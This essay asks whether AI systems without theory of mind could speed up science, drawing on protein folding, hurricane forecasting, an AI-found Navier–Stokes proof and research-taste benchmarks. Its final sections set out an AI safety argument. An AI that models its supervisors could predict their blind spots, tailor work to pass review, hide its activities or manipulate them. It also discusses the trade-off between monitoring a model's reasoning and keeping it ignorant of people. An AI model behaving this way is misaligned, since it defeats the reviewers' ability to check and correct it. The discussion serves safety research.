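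Karnofsky warns that PASTA might fool people to achieve its goals, which would take some grasp of what they believe. He does not say that it would lack theory of mind. Critics doubt that PASTA would be narrow, since automating every human activity that science needs may take roughly human-level general intelligence.

The claim that a system could speed up science without theory of mind has a modest version, in which the system speeds up research that people still direct, and an ambitious one, in which it does the research without them. Karnofsky's feedback loop requires something close to the ambitious version, because people remain a bottleneck as long as the work depends on them.

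### Proteins and hurricanes

The clearest support for the modest claim comes from systems that work only with physical data. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. It learned from sequences and measured shapes, and how a protein folds doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years, and AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

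Weather models are similar. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its WeatherNext model predicts tropical cyclones three days ahead as well as earlier models did two days ahead, a gain equal to roughly a decade of progress in forecasting. When Hurricane Isaias approached the United States in October 2026, conventional models at first showed it heading towards southeastern Louisiana. According to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), DeepMind's model correctly predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle.

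The hurricane expert Michael Lowry told KJZZ that such models find patterns in records of past weather instead of using the equations of atmospheric physics. So a system can make excellent predictions without a theory of mind or an explicit theory of the atmosphere.

People still do much of the work of forecasting hurricanes. In the Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Dan Brown of the US National Hurricane Center says individual models can "wildly flip" their predictions from one run to the next. His specialists decide which models suit a given storm and how to blend them. They also decide what to tell the public, which does require theory of mind. For example, residents who left home for a storm that missed them may not believe the next warning.

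AlphaFold and WeatherNext both speed up science, and neither appears to need a model of anyone's beliefs, which is enough to establish the modest claim. They provide little evidence about the ambitious claim, because each automates a single step of research that people had already defined.

### The Navier–Stokes proofs

Mathematics seems like a field where a system without theory of mind could do more than one step of the research, since a theorem is true or false whatever people believe. But the most impressive mathematical results of 2026 came from language models, which have some theory of mind.

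The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether the speed of a smooth flow could grow without limit within a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A group of about 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model found the proof in 88 hours. Another model took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

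This doesn't show that a system without theory of mind could have found the proof. Language models learn from human writing, and the leading ones do about as well as educated adults on written social questions. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet. They worked together, sending 2.7 million messages on this problem, about three per agent per hour. Whether a message is useful depends on what the recipient already knows, and keeping track of what others know is part of theory of mind.

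It is unclear how much the agents relied on theory of mind. They produced about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem, or roughly 48,000 per message, so most of their output was probably reasoning and not conversation. Some coordination also doesn't require agents to work out what the others know, such as when they all add their results to a list that every agent can read. A cleaner test would be to train a similar model on mathematics alone and see whether it could still find the proof.

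People also contributed their own theory of mind. OpenAI's researchers began the project after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The rumour was evidence that such problems could be solved, and using it meant reasoning about what other people knew. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, the researchers moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes. They also passed the best ideas from one group of agents to another.

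The general strategy came from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they combined an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows into one that blows up. Each flow needed only a smooth outside force, but the combined force could be rough, which broke the rules of the prize problem. Most specialists were using computer simulations at the time, so following the Madrid approach was unusual. Getting past the remaining obstacle was a great achievement by the agents, but it built on the two mathematicians' work.

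### Choosing a question

Some stages of research need theory of mind more than others. Choosing which questions are worth answering often depends on what people want. A cure matters, for example, because patients want to be well. A system could take such aims from its users without understanding them, as WeatherNext does. In some fields, a simple number can stand in for the aim. A system that improves AI models could try to lower their error on a fixed test without understanding why anyone wants a better model.

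Judging which of several promising projects to pursue is harder. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had AI safety researchers score research proposals, then tested whether models preferred the same ones. On 92 pairs of proposals, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher and 50% for guessing. Each model's margin of error is about ±10 percentage points.

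The test counts the researchers' preferences as the right answers, so a model with a low score may be a poor judge of research, or it may judge research well but by different standards from the researchers. Only the results of the projects could show whose choices were better.

### Designing experiments

Once someone has chosen the question, much of the remaining work deals with things rather than people. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments in eight areas of AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model. To separate this skill from programming, the test had the model describe each experiment in words and a separate AI coder carry it out. The model then used the results to plan the next experiment. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one powerful chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work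 under the same conditions, and compared the models with the best expert attempt on each task.

The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a result and a model reached it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled more slowly, about every 15 months.

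The models mostly combined or adjusted known methods. Among 540 of their submissions, none contained a component new to the literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either, which makes the result less damning for the models.

These models have some theory of mind, so TasteVal can't show that a system without it would do as well. But the tasks seem to require little of it. Someone else had set the problem, a program scored the answers, and no task required working with others in real time. The model did have to explain its experiments to the coder, but having to communicate made no clear difference. When Jaffe and Sherburn let Claude Opus 4.8 write the code itself, its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it gave instructions to a coder. However, the coder was also Opus 4.8, so the instructions went to a model with the same knowledge and habits.

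### Interpreting results

The models were worse than the experts at telling real improvements from chance. The strongest human researchers began by repeating the same run to see how much the score varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. This is a statistical weakness that a better understanding of people would not fix.

Real research seldom comes with a program that scores the answers. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and told the models only that a score existed. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, perhaps partly because it was difficult to work out what the people who set the task cared about. But the models also lost the feedback they normally got after each experiment, which could explain the drop just as well. Four tasks are also too few to be sure the drop was real.

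Theory of mind is more clearly needed to interpret other people's results. A reader who suspects that a team tried twenty analyses and published the one that worked is reasoning about the team's motives. A system that couldn't do this would have to look for statistical signs of trouble or repeat the experiment. That would often be slower, but the extra work might matter little if the system could run experiments easily.

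### Convincing others and studying people

Lean reduces the need for persuasion in mathematics, because nobody has to trust the author of a proof that a computer has checked. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians meant to prove, as Quanta Magazine points out. They may also want to understand why it is true. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic obtained a Lean-checked proof for a version of the Euler problem with an outside force, with the help of AI. Buckmaster called the first proof he received from a language model "the most horrendous I have ever read".

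A good explanation depends on what the reader already knows and where they are likely to get lost. Without theory of mind, a system could follow general rules, such as defining terms and keeping steps short, but it could not tell why a particular reader was stuck. This matters less if the reader is another AI system that can use even an ugly proof.

Theory of mind is hardest to do without in research on people. Even there, a system might predict some behaviour from records alone, as WeatherNext predicts storms without equations. It could learn from past hurricanes what share of a town usually evacuates. But suppose a false rumour spreads that the only bridge out is closed. People who believe it will stay even though the bridge is open, just as Sally looks in her basket and not in the box. To predict this, a system that had never seen such a case would need some way to represent the false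 belief.

The same applies to some research on machines. Baig and colleagues mention the problem of detecting deception in AI models, which depends on correctly attributing beliefs and intentions to them. A system without theory of mind could help design a faster chip, but it would be badly suited to telling whether another AI system was lying.

### Science as a social practice

Going through research stage by stage may miss that science is also a practice people share. They decide together which problems are interesting, criticise one another's work and train their successors. Tomasello and Moll made a related point about the origins of technology, that no individual is clever enough to invent mathematics alone. On this view, a machine that only produced results would be doing one part of science.

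Discussion can also improve judgement. In the study by Baig and colleagues, researchers read proposals separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs. Estimated agreement rose from 53% before discussion to 68% afterwards, counting only the later judgements that the researchers felt strongly about. Agreement does not guarantee accuracy, but some of the disagreements had arisen because one person had misread a proposal, and correcting a misreading does improve judgement.

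The dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result shows what can go wrong socially when AI solves a problem. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* argues that mathematics is as much about cultivating a community of experts as about solving problems. Mathematicians share early results because they trust one another not to rush in and finish the work first. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing after hearing rumours of Buckmaster and Alpöge's progress. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work. Even so, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the dispute raised the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. If mathematicians stop sharing early results, later work could slow down even though this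 problem was solved quickly.

One reply is that people can supply the social part. Forecasters already do this with WeatherNext, and mathematicians could choose the problems, explain the proofs and settle who deserves credit. People made the decisions that angered mathematicians in the Navier–Stokes dispute, so the dispute is not in itself a reason to reject this division of labour, but it does show that people can handle the social part badly.

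A system without theory of mind could still speed up science by doing the technical work while people do the social work, but the time people need would limit the speed-up. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 80 spent on technical work and 20 on discussion, persuasion and other social work. A system that does the technical work 100 times faster would cut the total to 20.8 days, making the project a little under five times as fast. Even if the technical work took no time, the project would still take 20 days, so it could never be more than five times as fast. If social work took only 5 of the original 100 days, the limit would be twenty times.

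These limits would weaken Karnofsky's feedback loop, in which the number of researchers no longer depends on the number of people. AI systems could avoid the limits by doing the social work among themselves. Karnofsky suggests "manager" AIs could assign tasks and "judge" AIs could look for errors in papers. A manager that has to work out why another system is stuck, or whether it is hiding a mistake, would still need something like theory of mind, even with no people involved.

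### Building scientific AI that does not model people

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), the AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant argue for more research on systems deliberately designed without "human models". These are models of what people prefer or approve of, or of how they think and behave.

Their main reason is that people need to check a system's work independently. Suppose a system designs a transport network for a city, and experts review the design. If the system has no information about the experts, a design that looks good to them is probably good, but if it has learned what they like to see, the design may look good only because it was made to please them. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, which makes a high mark weaker evidence of what the student knows.

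In a hypothetical example, a system produces 50 good designs and 50 bad ones, and experts approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. They approve 50 designs in total, of which 45, or 90%, are good. A second system produces the same mix but can predict what the experts overlook, so they approve 60% of its bad designs. They still approve 45 of the good designs, but they now approve 75 in total, so only 60% of the approved designs are good.

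Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about manipulation. A system with an accurate model of its supervisors could predict their mistakes and use this to hide its activities or talk them into something. They write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", so a small error in building the system could turn one into the other. A system that knew only physics might still have harmful goals, but it would be much worse at deceiving the people who could stop it.

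Leaving out human models does not remove the problem entirely. If developers repeatedly reject systems whose designs look wrong and accept the first one that passes, they may select a system whose faults they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant think this selection pressure is weaker, because it acts only when developers revise the system and not throughout its training.

Under a 2020 proposal called STEM AI, developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which examine what a system is computing, to check that it was not modeling anything outside those subjects. If this worked, people could get new materials or medicines from a system that had never learned how to influence them.

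The costs are considerable:

- People would have to turn every need into a precise technical task, and such descriptions tend to leave out things people care about.
- The system could not help much with making other AI systems safe, since that means thinking about people and what they want.
- It could therefore speed up dangerous technology without speeding up the safety work that might contain it.
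- It might simply be less capable, because learning to reason from human writing is probably much easier than learning to reason from scratch.

AlphaZero, a game-playing program that Karnofsky describes, is some evidence against the last worry. It began with random moves and became extremely good at chess by playing against itself. But the rules of chess determine who has won. Lean can also check whether a proof is valid, but not whether the theorem was worth proving, and laboratory sciences have no such check. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes system was about as far from STEM AI as a mathematical system can be, because it could read a stored copy of the internet.

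A capable system might also work out human psychology from technical material. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even abstract puzzles carry some information about the people who wrote them. Exam problems have tidy answers because tidy answers are easier for people to mark. Software requires confirmation before deleting a file, which suggests that people act hastily and regret it. A transport network is built for people, so it is hard even to state the problem of designing one without describing what they want.

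How much a system learns about people in this way probably depends on the task and the feedback. Physics reveals far less about people than marketing does, and rewarding only correct answers in physics reveals little more. If people also rate how the system reasons, their ratings show it what they find clear or convincing. But supervising the reasoning is also a safety measure, because it can catch a system that is thinking about the wrong things. Developers may therefore have to choose between watching a system closely and keeping it ignorant of people.

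The objection is stronger for broad systems than for narrow ones. WeatherNext learns from records of wind and temperature, so it is unlikely to work out how to flatter people. A system trained on all the engineering literature could infer a good deal about human habits, though it would have no practice using this knowledge in conversation. Excluding information about people from the training data would therefore probably be a more reliable way to delay skill at manipulation than to prevent it, and the delay would be shorter if the system could talk to people and learn from their replies.
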